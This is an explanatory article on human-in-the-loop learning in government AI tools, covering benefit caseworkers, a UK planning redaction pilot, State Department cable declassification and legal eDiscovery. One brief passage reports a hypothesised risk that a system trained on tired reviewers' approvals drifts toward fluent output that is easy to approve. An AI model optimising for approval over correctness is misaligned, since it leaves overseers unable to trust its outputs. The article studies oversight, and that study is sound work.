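# Human-in-the-loop learning in AI tools for officials: how officers correct, override and retrain the models they work with

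## How an officer's correction can change a model

Human-in-the-loop learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's judgements about a model's outputs to help improve the model. Public agencies now encounter it in everyday software, such as customs systems that propose which containers to open and benefits systems that fill in part of a form. An officer is a practitioner, such as a planner, inspector or caseworker, who has authority over the case and uses the tool in routine work. The officer can accept what the model proposes, correct it (change a field, a label or a sentence) or override it (decide against its recommendation). In some agencies these actions later change the model, while in others they change only the case at hand. People use the phrase "human in the loop" for both.

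### One corrected date

In an invented case, a caseworker in a housing benefit office opens a scanned letter from a tenant. A model has already entered 14 March, the date at the top of the letter, in the "date of change" field. But the tenant moved out on 2 March, and the benefit runs from that date, so the caseworker changes the field to 2 March and saves it.

If the software saves only the final value, nobody can later tell that the model made a mistake. If it saves the letter, the model's proposal and the caseworker's change, the agency can use the correction in any of four ways.

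An officer's correction may fix only the current case. The tenant gets the right amount, but the next letter with two dates in it produces the same error.

An officer's correction may become a training label, which is a recorded answer for one case, used to train or test a model. The letter and the caseworker's corrected date, 2 March, join a set of thousands of such pairs. Some months later, developers retrain the model on the set, test the new version on letters they held back, and release it. One date barely changes the model, and the caseworker may never notice a difference.

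An officer's correction may prompt someone to change a setting. An analyst who sees the correction might add a line to the model's prompt telling it to use the date of the event, not the date of the letter, or might have the software leave the field blank when the model's confidence falls below some threshold. The model's weights stay the same, but the tool behaves differently. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a similar practice at a pump manufacturer, where technicians and data analysts work out together why an anomaly detector flagged a pump, then record what they learned in separate software as a rule that staff can read.

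Managers may also act on a pattern of corrections, even when nobody acts on a single one. If a quarterly report shows that caseworkers in six offices keep changing the same field, managers may order a new version or switch the feature off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out this arrangement for a hospital, where a radiologist overrides one output, a clinical safety officer reviews the patterns across overrides, and a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups. A count of overrides can be enough to start this kind of change, even if nobody saved the corrected values in a form fit for training.

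A learning loop is the path by which officers' corrections, overrides or findings change later versions of a model, whether through training, settings or management. Somebody has to control that path. Herrmann also interviewed staff at a German car maker's chassis division, where software warned of coming machine failures and operators had to walk over and inspect each false alarm. Managers feared that operators would adjust the warning thresholds to spare themselves maintenance work, and considered letting only a few "key users" make changes. Operators objected that key users would know too little about the machines. An alternative was to let staff make provisional changes, which a team would check against past cases before making them permanent. These were options under discussion, and the interviews can't show which works better. The same argument is likely in a public office, because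 a caseworker who can alter a threshold can also lighten her own caseload.

### Checking a decision and teaching a model

By typing 2 March, the caseworker stopped a wrong date from setting a tenant's benefit. This was oversight, a person's power to check, change or stop an output before it takes effect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), likewise stresses the time in which an operator can still step in. The caseworker's correction also produced a record that might improve the model, though the record does not help this tenant.

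People can oversee a model without teaching it, or teach it without overseeing it. A caseworker who rejects a suggestion is overseeing the model, but the model can't learn from the rejection if the software doesn't store it. A contractor who labels last year's letters is teaching the model without overseeing any decision.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, base much of their case against the phrase "human in the loop" on the difference between training and inference. Their title borrows from "greenwashing" because they think the phrase makes decision systems look safe without anyone showing what the human achieves. They accept that one kind of real loop exists, in which people's feedback improves a model round after round, but they treat it as an extension of training and point out that such loops "are not designed to provide oversight". A deployed tool usually performs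 inference, applying what a model learned earlier to a new case. So they want readers to ask whether the human is present during training or inference and, if during inference, what evidence shows that the human has any effect.

They also hold that learning systems of this kind are nowhere near being deployed where the consequences are serious. Their main distinction doesn't depend on this claim, which seems too strong if it covers periodic retraining, since customs services have retrained selection models on what their inspectors find.

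The EDPS notes that even operators with the formal power to override a system may hold back, because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. As an example of missing authority, it cites the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used to standardise British school grades in 2020. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

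### In, on and over the loop

The term "human-in-the-loop" is confusing partly because its meanings come from different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three that have been conflated. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In debates on autonomous weapons, it is a person who must authorise an action, and in machine learning, it is a person whose interactions train the model. The training sense was long the common one in computing. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that "human-in-the-loop" often meant interactive training, while "algorithm-in-the-loop" described a person who accepts or rejects a machine's advice.

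Governance documents sort the arrangements by how much control the person has. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, says that a human is in the loop when no decision goes ahead unless that person acts to allow it. A human over the loop monitors the system and can take control when something unexpected happens. The framework also calls this role "on the loop", and uses "out of the loop" for systems that nobody can override.

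In the housing office, the caseworker is in the loop if the form can't go forward until she confirms the date. She is on the loop, also called over the loop, if the date of 14 March takes effect at midnight unless she changes it. A manager who watches the error figures and can change the confidence threshold is also over the loop, because the framework counts adjusting a running system's parameters as part of that role. Several of these labels can apply to one tool at once. Suade, a regulatory software firm that the PDPC uses as an example, keeps a human in the loop when customers interpret its model's results and a human over the loop when it tunes the model.

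Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the difference is one of kind. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process yields no output without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning that the person is outside the default chain of events but can prevent, change or override its result. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) explains that, in this scheme, oversight proper belongs with the corrective role. This conflicts with the PDPC's ranking, in which the person in the loop gives the most active oversight. The disagreement matters in practice because a compulsory "confirm" button shows that the caseworker took part in the decision, but not whether she checked the date. Timing also matters. The tutors in the UI design study reviewed logs of students' chats with an AI after the event, when their comments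 could improve later answers but the student had already read the old one.

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that many systems called "human in the loop" are better described as "AI in the loop", because a person runs the process and the AI assists. In their example, a doctor prescribes steroids to a diabetic patient and gets a prompt to reconsider. The doctor decides, and the treatment would go on without the software. The label changes what one should measure. Accuracy is a useful measure when the machine is in charge, but a system run by a person should be judged by whether patients, or tenants, end up better off. The label also changes where to look for bias, because the person's reading of the output becomes a source of error alongside the data.

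Some of the tools officials use are hard to classify as automated or not. Natarajan and colleagues place fraud detection, where AI flags transactions and people confirm them, on the automated side. Yet an investigator may have full authority over every case on her desk while the model selects which cases reach her. Wilson and colleagues object to this kind of relabelling in general, arguing that "computers in the loop" still suggests a loop where a deployed decision system has none.

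### Which cases a model gets to learn from

A learning loop can only use answers that somebody has recorded, so it matters how cases are chosen for labelling. In active learning, the system selects the cases whose labels are expected to improve the model most, often those where its predictions are least certain, and a person labels them. With 10,000 unlabelled letters and time to label 200, it would skip the obvious ones and select letters with two competing dates. An officer's ordinary corrections depend instead on which cases she handles and what the model suggests.

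Inspection and enforcement add a harder problem, known as selective labels, in which outcomes are known only for the cases that someone chose to examine. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that named the problem, uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them.

Suppose a licensing office receives 1,000 renewal applications. Its model flags 100, and officers examine those and find faults in 40. The other 900 go through unexamined. The office then retrains the model on the 100 that officers examined.

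The new model can learn what separated the 40 faulty files from the 60 false alarms. If most of the false alarms were restaurants that had merely changed address, it can stop flagging such restaurants. The office also knows that 40% of the old model's flags were right, but it doesn't know what share of all faults that model caught, because that depends on how many of the 900 unflagged files were faulty.

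| Faults hidden among the 900 | Faults in all 1,000 | Share the model caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 9 | 49 | 82% |
| 90 | 130 | 31% |

The office's records look identical in every row, and the new model can't learn from them what the missed faults look like. If the 100 flagged files were all restaurants, leaving the 900 unflagged files out of training means the model has to guess about taxi firms from restaurants. Marking the 900 as faultless is worse, because every hidden fault becomes a wrong label that teaches the model to keep missing it. Either way, the retrained model then chooses the next 100 files to flag.

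Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that repeated retraining of this kind can end as far from the right model as possible. In their example, 90% of cases are of type −1 and 10% are of type +1, and every case is in truth positive. The model has a single weight θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It gives a case of type x the score θx and converts that score into a probability of being positive. The outcome is revealed only if the score is zero or more.

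With all outcomes visible, the best weight is 0, which gives everyone a probability of one half, because any larger weight would lower the probability for the −1 cases, which are nine-tenths of the population. But once the office deploys a model with any weight above 0, it sees outcomes only for the +1 cases. These are all positive, so retraining raises θ to B. The model then gives the −1 cases the lowest probability it can, although all of them are positive too.

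This constructed example shows that no general guarantee exists, but not how often real tools drift so far. The paper's proposed remedy keeps the unexamined cases in training, assumes upper and lower limits on the chance that each is positive, and trains against the worst case within those limits. In a simulated lending task, this came close to retraining with every outcome known. The limits must be believable and narrow enough to be useful, since a range of 0 to 1 is always correct but helps little. The more direct remedy is to examine some unflagged cases too, which customs services call exploration.

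This problem affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for judging a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

### When acceptance is not agreement

An officer can examine a case and still label it wrongly. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how far people are held to account.

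*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the housing office case. In it, 2,784 online workers saw ten tables of company emissions, each with a value supposedly filled in by AI, and judged whether the value was correct. Half the workers only had to mark an error. The other half also had to type the right number, and they made fewer corrections and let more wrong values through. They also wrongly rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%, a gap that disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors). Workers who thought well of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate workers made no difference.

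Workers caught 82% of garbled numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules. The wrong date in the tenant's letter is closer to the second kind, because 14 March does appear on the page and only someone who knows that benefit runs from the date of the move would notice the mistake. Caseworkers know their rules better than online workers paid about £2 for the task, so these percentages won't apply directly to them.

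This makes the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that officers accept unchanged, hard to interpret. Suppose a model fills in 1,000 fields and officers change 50, which gives an acceptance rate of 95%. The model may have made 50 errors that the officers all caught, or 100 errors of which they caught half. In the second case, 50 tenants have wrong dates, and if accepted fields count as labels, those 50 errors enter the training set marked as confirmed by a human. The PDPC warns of "reinforcement bias" when developers reuse data that has already passed through a model.

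Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve quickly, training treats their approvals as success, and the system drifts towards fluent output that is easy to approve. They present this as a risk and haven't measured it in a working system. They suggest a check that any office could run, which is to plant known errors among the suggestions and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers start to disagree with the model less often, this count can help show whether the model has improved or the staff have become more compliant.

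### What to ask of any tool

The effect of an officer's correction varies by agency. It depends on whether she can edit the output, reject it or stop the process, and whether she has the time and backing to do so. It also depends on whether the system records only the final value or also the model's proposal and the reason for the change. Finally, it depends on who or what changes the model afterwards, which may be a scheduled retraining run, an analyst with access to the prompt, an outside supplier, a committee, or nobody.

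The time a tool saves depends on how carefully the caseworker checks its suggestions. If filling in the date by hand takes 60 seconds, and one suggestion in ten needs a 40-second correction, corrections take an average of 4 seconds per suggestion. The tool then saves her 46 seconds if she glances at the field for 10 seconds, but only 6 if she spends 50 seconds reading the letter, which is how she finds 2 March. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that oversight and saving time inherently conflict for general-purpose AI, because meaningful oversight uses up the time, attention and expertise that the tool was supposed to free. This argument is more convincing for a drafted analysis than for a single field, where a good interface could highlight the sentence containing the date.

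Training a model on officers' decisions can introduce bias, because some cases never get a label and officers may accept the model's output without paying attention. The agency may not be able to tell which cases are missing or which acceptances were inattentive.

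## Planning officers who confirm every redaction

The housing caseworker could correct the tenant's date because the model had shown it to her. In autumn 2025, planning officers at four UK authorities began piloting a tool that also presents its output for confirmation. Among other things, it finds personal information that a council should not publish. If it misses a name, the officer is not shown a redaction to check and may not notice the omission.

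### Publishing applications and protecting people

England's planning authorities receive more than 500,000 applications a year, according to MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026), a post by the housing ministry's digital planning team. An application usually consists of a form, a site plan, drawings and perhaps a statement arguing the applicant's case. Planning law, quoted in the First-tier Tribunal's *Victor Mishiku v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), requires each authority to keep a public register with a copy of each application and its drawings, while data protection law requires it to protect the personal information in those documents. Somebody therefore has to go through the documents and redact, or permanently remove, what the public should not see.

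In 2015, Basildon Borough Council put a planning statement online without redacting the names and ages of a family's members or the descriptions of their disabilities and mental health, and left it there for seven weeks. Local Government Lawyer's *Tribunal halves fine for disclosure of sensitive information in planning case* reports that the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined the council £150,000, and that a tribunal later halved the fine. The council argued that planning law obliged it to publish, an argument the tribunal called "manifestly ill-founded". The council had no procedure for a second person to check such statements, and it could not work out which employee had approved this one for publication.

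Redacting too much is also a mistake, because the public has a right to see the register. In the Mishiku case, a man asked Ealing council for the details it had blacked out on an application form. The First-tier Tribunal found that all but one of the withheld items were personal data. In May 2026, almost three years after the request, it ordered the council to release the name of one of the site's owners.

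Councils also differ in what they redact. The Planning Portal, the national website for applications, redacts applicants' contact details but leaves their names and postal addresses. Birmingham City Council's *Information sharing or redaction* lists applicants' names and addresses among the details it removes. Slough Borough Council's *Redaction policy for planning applications and associated documents* adds vehicle registration plates. Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, sent freedom-of-information requests to 44 authorities in healthcare, government and higher education. Half replied that they had no formal redaction policy, and only one authority was using AI to redact documents.

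### Three jobs inside the planning software

Malmqvist and Barber (2026) describe the pilot tool in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*. Barber works for Arcus Global, which supplies the planning software the tool runs inside, so the paper is a developer's account of its own product. The four authorities, which include a London borough and a large rural area, each handle between 2,000 and 6,000 applications a year.

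When a document arrives, the tool converts each page to an image and sends the images to a commercial vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together. Ordinary code then checks that the model's answer has the expected format and filters out likely false detections. If the answer is unusable, the tool can try again with a more explicit prompt.

The simplest job is filling in fields. The tool proposes a title, date and scale for each document, and the officer checks these against the document alongside, corrects any errors and saves the record.

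For drawings, the officer chooses which features to look for, such as a north arrow or a scale bar, and the tool draws boxes around any it finds. A fixed rule can then test the result. By law, a plan must have an identified scale and show the direction of north. For a site location plan, the rule requires at least one north arrow, detected with sufficient confidence, and a piece of text that matches a scale the authority accepts, such as 1:1250 or 1:2500. The officer confirms the finding or overrides it. If the model misses a hand-drawn arrow, the plan fails the test until the officer sees the arrow and overrides the result. The rule tests only the printed text, so it can't confirm that the drawing is actually at 1:1250.

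The tool lists possible personal information, giving each item's type (such as a name or an email address), its text and the model's confidence in it. The software redacts only the items that the officer confirms. It deletes the underlying text rather than just covering it with a black box, then checks that nothing can be recovered from those places.

An audit log that nobody can alter links the tool's suggestions, the officer's selections, the position of each redaction and a digital fingerprint of the final file. With this log, a council in Basildon's position could at least find out what the tool had suggested and what the officer had selected.

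These jobs differ in how easily an officer can notice that the model has missed something. Every document should have a title and every site plan a north arrow, so an empty field or an unmarked plan is a reason to look again. But an officer doesn't know in advance how many names a planning statement contains, so a list with two missing looks complete.

### The rule against learned self-approval

Malmqvist and Barber call their design "AI-in-the-loop", using the term as Natarajan and colleagues do. They contrast it with systems in which the AI acts alone and passes only the exceptions to a person. Other suppliers to councils also promise human review. Leeds City Council, for example, records that its officers review and approve drafts from a tool called Xylo Core.

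During the pilot, the tool sends cases the model is unsure about to people first for additional review, a form of active learning. But the system "does not learn to self-approve", so an officer must still confirm the next email address, however many she has already confirmed in a row.

This rule requires officers to keep confirming items that the tool almost always gets right, and Mitchell and colleagues expect reviewers to tire when approval is repetitive. It also protects against only one kind of error. Confirming each redaction lets an officer stop the tool from removing something that belongs on the register, as in Ealing. The rule does not prevent the opposite error, which occurred in Basildon, because a name stays in the published file unless someone confirms its redaction, even if the tool found it and the officer skipped it by accident.

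Malmqvist and Barber say that the tool is meant to learn from human oversight, but they don't explain whether confirmed and rejected items retrain any model, how often this happens or who approves a new version. The vision-language models belong to outside providers, so the developers can most easily change the prompts, filters and rules. The next stage planned in the paper is one such change, adding validation rules in response to feedback from the pilot.

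### What the proof of concept measured

All the published results come from a controlled proof-of-concept test, which preceded the pilot and used 440 documents from two authorities. The median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35, and users accepted 92% of the tool's suggestions. Model charges were about 4.6 US cents per document.

The largest pilot authority receives about 6,000 applications a year. If each came with ten documents (an assumed figure), saving 30 seconds per document would free 500 hours of staff time for about $2,800 in model charges. Whether the saving is real depends on what people did in the 35 seconds they spent on each document with the tool. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, they could read 140 words in that time. Many planning documents are drawings with little text, but nobody can read a long planning statement in 35 seconds, or in the 65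 seconds the manual process took, so that process may have relied on skimming too.

For personal information, the main measure was recall, the share of the items that should be found that the tool does find.

| Type of personal information | Recall | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 0.99 | 10 |
| Phone numbers | 0.98 | 20 |
| Names | 0.97 | 30 |
| Addresses | 0.94 | 60 |
| Signatures | 0.92 | 80 |
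| All types | 0.96 | 40 |

The new tool is a clear improvement on an older method, which combined a statistical text model with word lists and fixed patterns and reached 0.90 for names and 0.85 for addresses on a matched set of documents. The paper does not report how many listed items were false detections, which determines how much the officer has to strike out. It also does not break down the 92% acceptance rate by fields, redactions and drawings.

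The developers measured recall against labels from planners who had already prepared the documents for publication, generally one planner per label. A recall of 0.96 therefore means that the tool found 96% of what one planner had marked. The test counted no error when the planner and the tool both missed a name, and a false detection when the tool found a name that the planner had missed. The labels also depend on local policy, because redacting an applicant's address is correct in Birmingham but would be excessive under the Planning Portal's settings. Having two planners label the same documents would have shown how often they disagree.

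The project does not appear to have published any results from the live pilot by early December 2026. Performance may well be lower there. Chen cites research in which automated redaction tools found only 67% of the relevant items in real clinical settings, although other systems had scored 97% or 98% on prepared data. More recently, *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that PlanAssist, a different planning tool that Google DeepMind developed with the UK government, cuts the time for assessing householder applications by up to 58%. That figure does not measure redaction.

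### Two items that never reach the list

Suppose a planning statement and its attachments contain 50 items of personal information. At its reported average recall of 0.96, the tool finds 48 of them. It also lists four things that aren't personal information, such as the name of a pub. The officer sees 52 lines, confirms 48 and strikes out the four false detections, judging every line correctly. The software permanently removes the 48 items, and the council publishes the document with the other two still in it.

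The log for this document shows 48 acceptances out of 52 suggestions, or 92%. A much worse tool could produce the same rate.

| | Personal items listed | False detections listed | Acceptance rate | Personal items published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported recall (0.96) | 48 | 4 | 92% | 2 |
| Half that recall (0.48) | 24 | 2 | 92% | 26 |
| Reported recall, then a stricter threshold | 46 | 1 | 98% | 4 |

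The last row shows what might happen if the developers learned only from the log. They see officers striking out false detections, so they raise the confidence an item needs before it appears on the list. This removes three of the four false detections, but also two real items the model was less sure about. Officers now accept 98% of suggestions and have fewer lines to check. The tool has improved on every measure in the log, but it publishes twice as much personal information as before.

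Retraining a model on the log would run into the same problem. The log shows which items officers confirmed as personal information and which they rejected as false alarms, but it has no examples of personal information that the model failed to recognise. If the developers treat all unlisted text as harmless, the two missed items will be mislabelled, like the hidden faults among the unexamined licence applications. An officer who notices a missed name while reading the document can supply such an example if the software lets her add the name and records that she did.

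Having people check uncertain cases first solves only part of this problem. They can catch a name that the model gave a low score, but not a handwritten name it failed to read or a surname it confidently took for the name of a house, because neither has an uncertain score. If reviewers read the whole document, they may find these names too, but only in documents the model picked out.

Average recall is also a poor guide to how many documents are safe to publish. If the tool had an independent 4% chance of missing each item, it would fully redact only 13% of documents with 50 items, compared with 82% of documents with five. In practice misses probably cluster, because one bad scan can make the tool miss a whole page of names. More documents would then be fully redacted, but a few would have many more misses.

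The model may also miss some groups' names more often than others. Chen cites a study by Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, who found that software for masking personal information made more errors on names associated with Black and Asian or Pacific Islander people. The planning paper's figure of 0.97 for names is an average, so it doesn't show whether this tool has the same fault. The log couldn't show it either, because missed names aren't recorded there.

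### Finding what the model missed

The most direct way to find missed items is to read the documents. For *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, two eye doctors read 480 clinic notes after software had redacted them for identifying details. They found ten details it had missed: seven names of private clinics, an address and two mistyped dates. One date had a double slash between the month and year where the day should have been, but a person reading the note would recognise it as a date at once.

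Officers who read everything lose much of the time the tool saves. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) used a second, stronger AI model for most of the reading. Their tool, bc2, removes signs of race from police reports because California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision without that information. The stronger model checked the redacted reports for any remaining signs of race, and people labelled a sample so the researchers could correct for the model's mistakes.

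The first version of bc2 had failed to redact something in 30.0% of the reports, partly because it did not consistently recognise abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. The developers rewrote the prompts to cover such cases, and the share fell to 6.7%. They found the problems and measured the improvement on the same reports, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. The planning tool's developers could use the same kind of learning loop, which changes the prompts but not the underlying commercial model.

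Reports from users are a weaker guide. Prosecutors must read the redacted text to decide on a charge, so they are more likely to notice a miss than an officer checking a list. Even so, the offices that use bc2 reported incomplete redaction in only 0.7% of the reports it processed. Prosecutors in Contra Costa County abandoned race-blind review because of incomplete redaction in 678 of 17,933 referred cases, compared with two of 10,737 in San Luis Obispo County. Police paperwork may differ between the counties, but a gap this wide suggests that the offices also differ in what they notice or bother to report.

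How the tool displays its suggestions may also matter. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* describes how annotators marked identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports. They worked faster when software had already marked the text, with little difference in quality, although the researchers warn that a poor tool could lower quality. The annotators had to find every identifier in a report, whereas an officer with a list is asked only about the items on it.

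A council could test whether its officers look beyond the list by adapting Mitchell and colleagues' idea of planting known errors. The software would leave a few correctly detected names off the list, count how many the officers add, and restore the rest before publication. The council could also have someone read a random sample of documents in full. In a sample of 200 documents with five personal items each, a tool with 0.96 recall would miss about 40 items. Each would be an example that the ordinary log can't supply. At five minutes a document, the reading would take about 17 hours.

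## Records reviewers whose decisions train a document classifier

Planning officers confirm every redaction before a document goes online. The US State Department gives its reviewers a smaller role in declassifying old diplomatic cables. For cables from 1998, reviewers decided about a fifth of the cases, and the department accepted a model's proposal to declassify the rest. The model had learned from the reviewers' earlier decisions to declassify or withhold cables. Those decisions served as labels, so the reviewers did no separate labelling.

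### Three piles of cables

Cables are the formal reports that pass between Washington and US embassies. By executive order, classified records of lasting historical value are declassified after 25 years unless a review finds grounds to exempt them. In a 2023 article for the American Historical Association, Jeffery Charlston, chief of the State Department's review division, wrote that over 100,000 cables a year needed review and that he expected the number to pass 650,000 by 2030.

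Reviewers used to open the cables one at a time and click "declassify" or "exempt". Eric Stein, the official who proposed the project, told the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Advisory Committee that reviewers declassified 98% to 99% of them (*FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023, a transcript from the Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman).

Between October 2022 and January 2023, five data scientists trained a classifier on reviewers' 2020 and 2021 decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. They then tested it on about 78,000 cables from 1997, which reviewers had also read in full. Stein said the team "assumed" that the training decisions were perfect, and he acknowledged the risk of doing so. The first versions were 50% to 60% accurate, and some of the oddest results came from badly structured data rather than the cables' contents.

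The model scores each cable from 0 to 1. It proposes declassifying cables that score below 0.10 and exempting those that score above 0.90, and the rest go to a person (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024, *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*). In the 1997 test, 99.29% of its proposals to declassify matched the reviewers' decisions, as did 81.43% of its proposals to exempt.

The classifier's first live use was on the 1998 cables. Its training data came from the mid-1990s and contained nothing about the bombings of two US embassies in East Africa that August, so reviewers first read a sample of the new cables and the data scientists retrained the model on the reviewers' decisions. The model then sorted all the cables from 1998.

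| Model's first proposal | Cables | Share | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 72,891 | 60% | Random sample |
| Exempt | 1,427 | 1% | Every cable |
| Unsure | 47,218 | 39% | Manual review, reduced after retraining |

In the first check, reviewers agreed with 99.9% of the sampled proposals to declassify and 86.9% of the proposals to exempt. The data scientists retrained the model on the results, and it then made confident predictions for more than 91% of the cables. In a second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of 2,037 proposals to declassify, but with only 58.1% of 405 proposals to exempt, rather than the 85% the team had expected.

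Stehle and colleagues traced the gap to a misreading of the declassification guidance, although the retrained model had seemed the obvious cause. They say that reminding the reviewers of the policy resolved it, so the learning loop changed how the reviewers worked as well as the model. They give no agreement figure from after the reminder, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the misreading explains.

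### What 99% agreement leaves out

A program that declassified every cable would agree with the reviewers 98% to 99% of the time, so the model's 99.29% is less impressive than it looks. The number of cables that reviewers withheld but the model would have released matters more.

According to figures given to the FOIA committee, the model proposed declassifying about 48,000 of the 1997 cables, including about 350 that reviewers had decided to exempt. If reviewers exempted 1% to 2% of that year's 78,000 cables, they exempted between 780 and 1,560. The 350 disputed cables would be roughly 22% to 45% of those the reviewers wanted to protect.

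Some of these 350 may have been the reviewers' mistakes. David Kirby, who managed the department's electronic archive, told the committee that reviewers sided with the model in many cases when his team showed them the conflicts. Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland, asked what would happen at scale, since an error rate of 2% means 20,000 errors in a million documents. Stein asked in return whether the department should release nothing. Kirby suggested that people might make errors more than 2% of the time, which is plausible, but he had no measured rate.

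Measuring such a rate is difficult because later events don't reliably show which decisions were right. Declassifying a cable by mistake may cause visible harm, but the mistake may also go unnoticed. If a harmless cable is withheld, historians can't point out the error because they can't read the cable.

### Reading from the top of the list

Baron also told the committee that lawyers use a method that needs far less training data. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for the ones relevant to the dispute. With continuous active learning, the lawyers' ordinary reading trains the model as they go:

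1. A reviewer marks a few documents as relevant or not relevant.
2. The model trains on those labels and ranks every unread document.
3. The reviewer reads the top batch, typically a few hundred documents, and marks each one.
4. The model retrains on all the labels so far and ranks the remaining documents again.
5. The reviewer repeats steps 3 and 4 until someone decides to stop.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, use a version that retrains after every single decision.

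The method usually selects the documents most likely to be relevant rather than those the model is least certain about. Lawyers have to find the relevant documents anyway, so labelling them adds almost no work. A customs service, by contrast, gives up some revenue when it inspects uncertain cases to train its model.

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, of which 500 are relevant, and the team reads 200 at a time.

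| Documents read | Relevant in this batch | Relevant so far | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 60 | 12% |
| 400 | 120 | 180 | 36% |
| 600 | 130 | 310 | 62% |
| 800 | 80 | 390 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 440 | 88% |
| 1,200 | 20 | 460 | 92% |
| 1,400 | 5 | 465 | 93% |

The first batches contain fewer relevant documents because the model has little to learn from, and the last ones because few relevant documents remain. After reading 1,400 documents, the team has found 93% of the relevant ones. In random order, it would have had to read about 9,300 to find as many.

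But the team can't see the last column, because it doesn't know that there are 500 relevant documents. It knows only that the latest batch contained five. The search may be nearly complete, or the model may have found the kind of relevant document it recognises and ranked another kind, perhaps emails that use a project's code name, near the bottom.

Researchers have proposed many rules for when to stop reviewing. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes heuristic rules, based on general patterns such as a falling yield, and certification rules, which have a formal statistical guarantee. Some rules also change which documents the reviewer reads. In *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023) added a text classifier to an existing rule without asking reviewers for more labels.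 The new rule did better than several alternatives on legal and medical collections. A rule that works well across test collections can still fail on a particular lawsuit, so it helps to look at the documents the team has left unread.

### Sampling the unread pile

In the example, 8,600 documents remain unread. The team reads 400 of them, picked at random, and finds that two, or 0.5%, are relevant. Lawyers call this share elusion. If the share is the same across all 8,600, the team has missed 43 relevant documents and found 465 of 508, a recall of 92%.

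Two relevant documents are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 missed documents to about 154, so recall could be between 75% and 99%. A sample of 2,000 with eight relevant documents would narrow that range to between 87% and 97%, but the team would have to read more documents to check the search than it read to carry it out. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that it is impractical for a lone investigator to label a sample just to decide when to stop.

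Elusion can also be misleading when relevant documents are rare. If the team had found only 250 of the 500 relevant documents, elusion would still be just 2.9%. A team that samples again after every batch and stops at the first good result will sometimes stop because of a lucky sample.

In the second check of the State Department's cables, reviewers disagreed with about ten of the 2,037 proposals to declassify. The department accepted such proposals for roughly 97,000 of the 1998 cables, or 80%. At the same rate of disagreement, reviewers would have objected to about 480 of those, with a 95% interval from about 230 to 880.

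The estimate depends on how independently the reviewers judged. Kirby explained that the software sorts the cables into piles before the reviewers' first pass. A reviewer who knows a cable comes from the "declassify" pile may read it less suspiciously, which is automation bias. Mixing the sampled cables with others and hiding the model's proposal would strengthen the check.

### When the reviewers disagree

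The early evidence for machine-assisted legal review came from public competitions. In 2009, entrants in a US government-run evaluation searched 569,034 emails for those relevant to given topics, and at most 1.5% of the emails were relevant to any one topic. Cormack and Grossman recount that the results that established the approach ranged from 69% recall at 88% precision (the share of selected documents that are relevant) to 87% recall at 67% precision.

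Language models have since changed what reviewers contribute. *Beyond the Bar* tested GPT-4 in a live legal matter without labelled training examples. It gave the model a review protocol, the instructions that senior lawyers already write for junior ones. In such a system, reviewers' decisions can still test the instructions, but they no longer train the model.

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. One review used aiR, a language-model tool from the software company Relativity. *Gen AI TAR*, by Cameron, describes the other, in which a team of 24 reviewers used Relativity's older active-learning tool. An expert read a random 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant. Of those 73, aiR had found 88% and the human team 64%. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a cut of about 98% in lawyers' review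 time.

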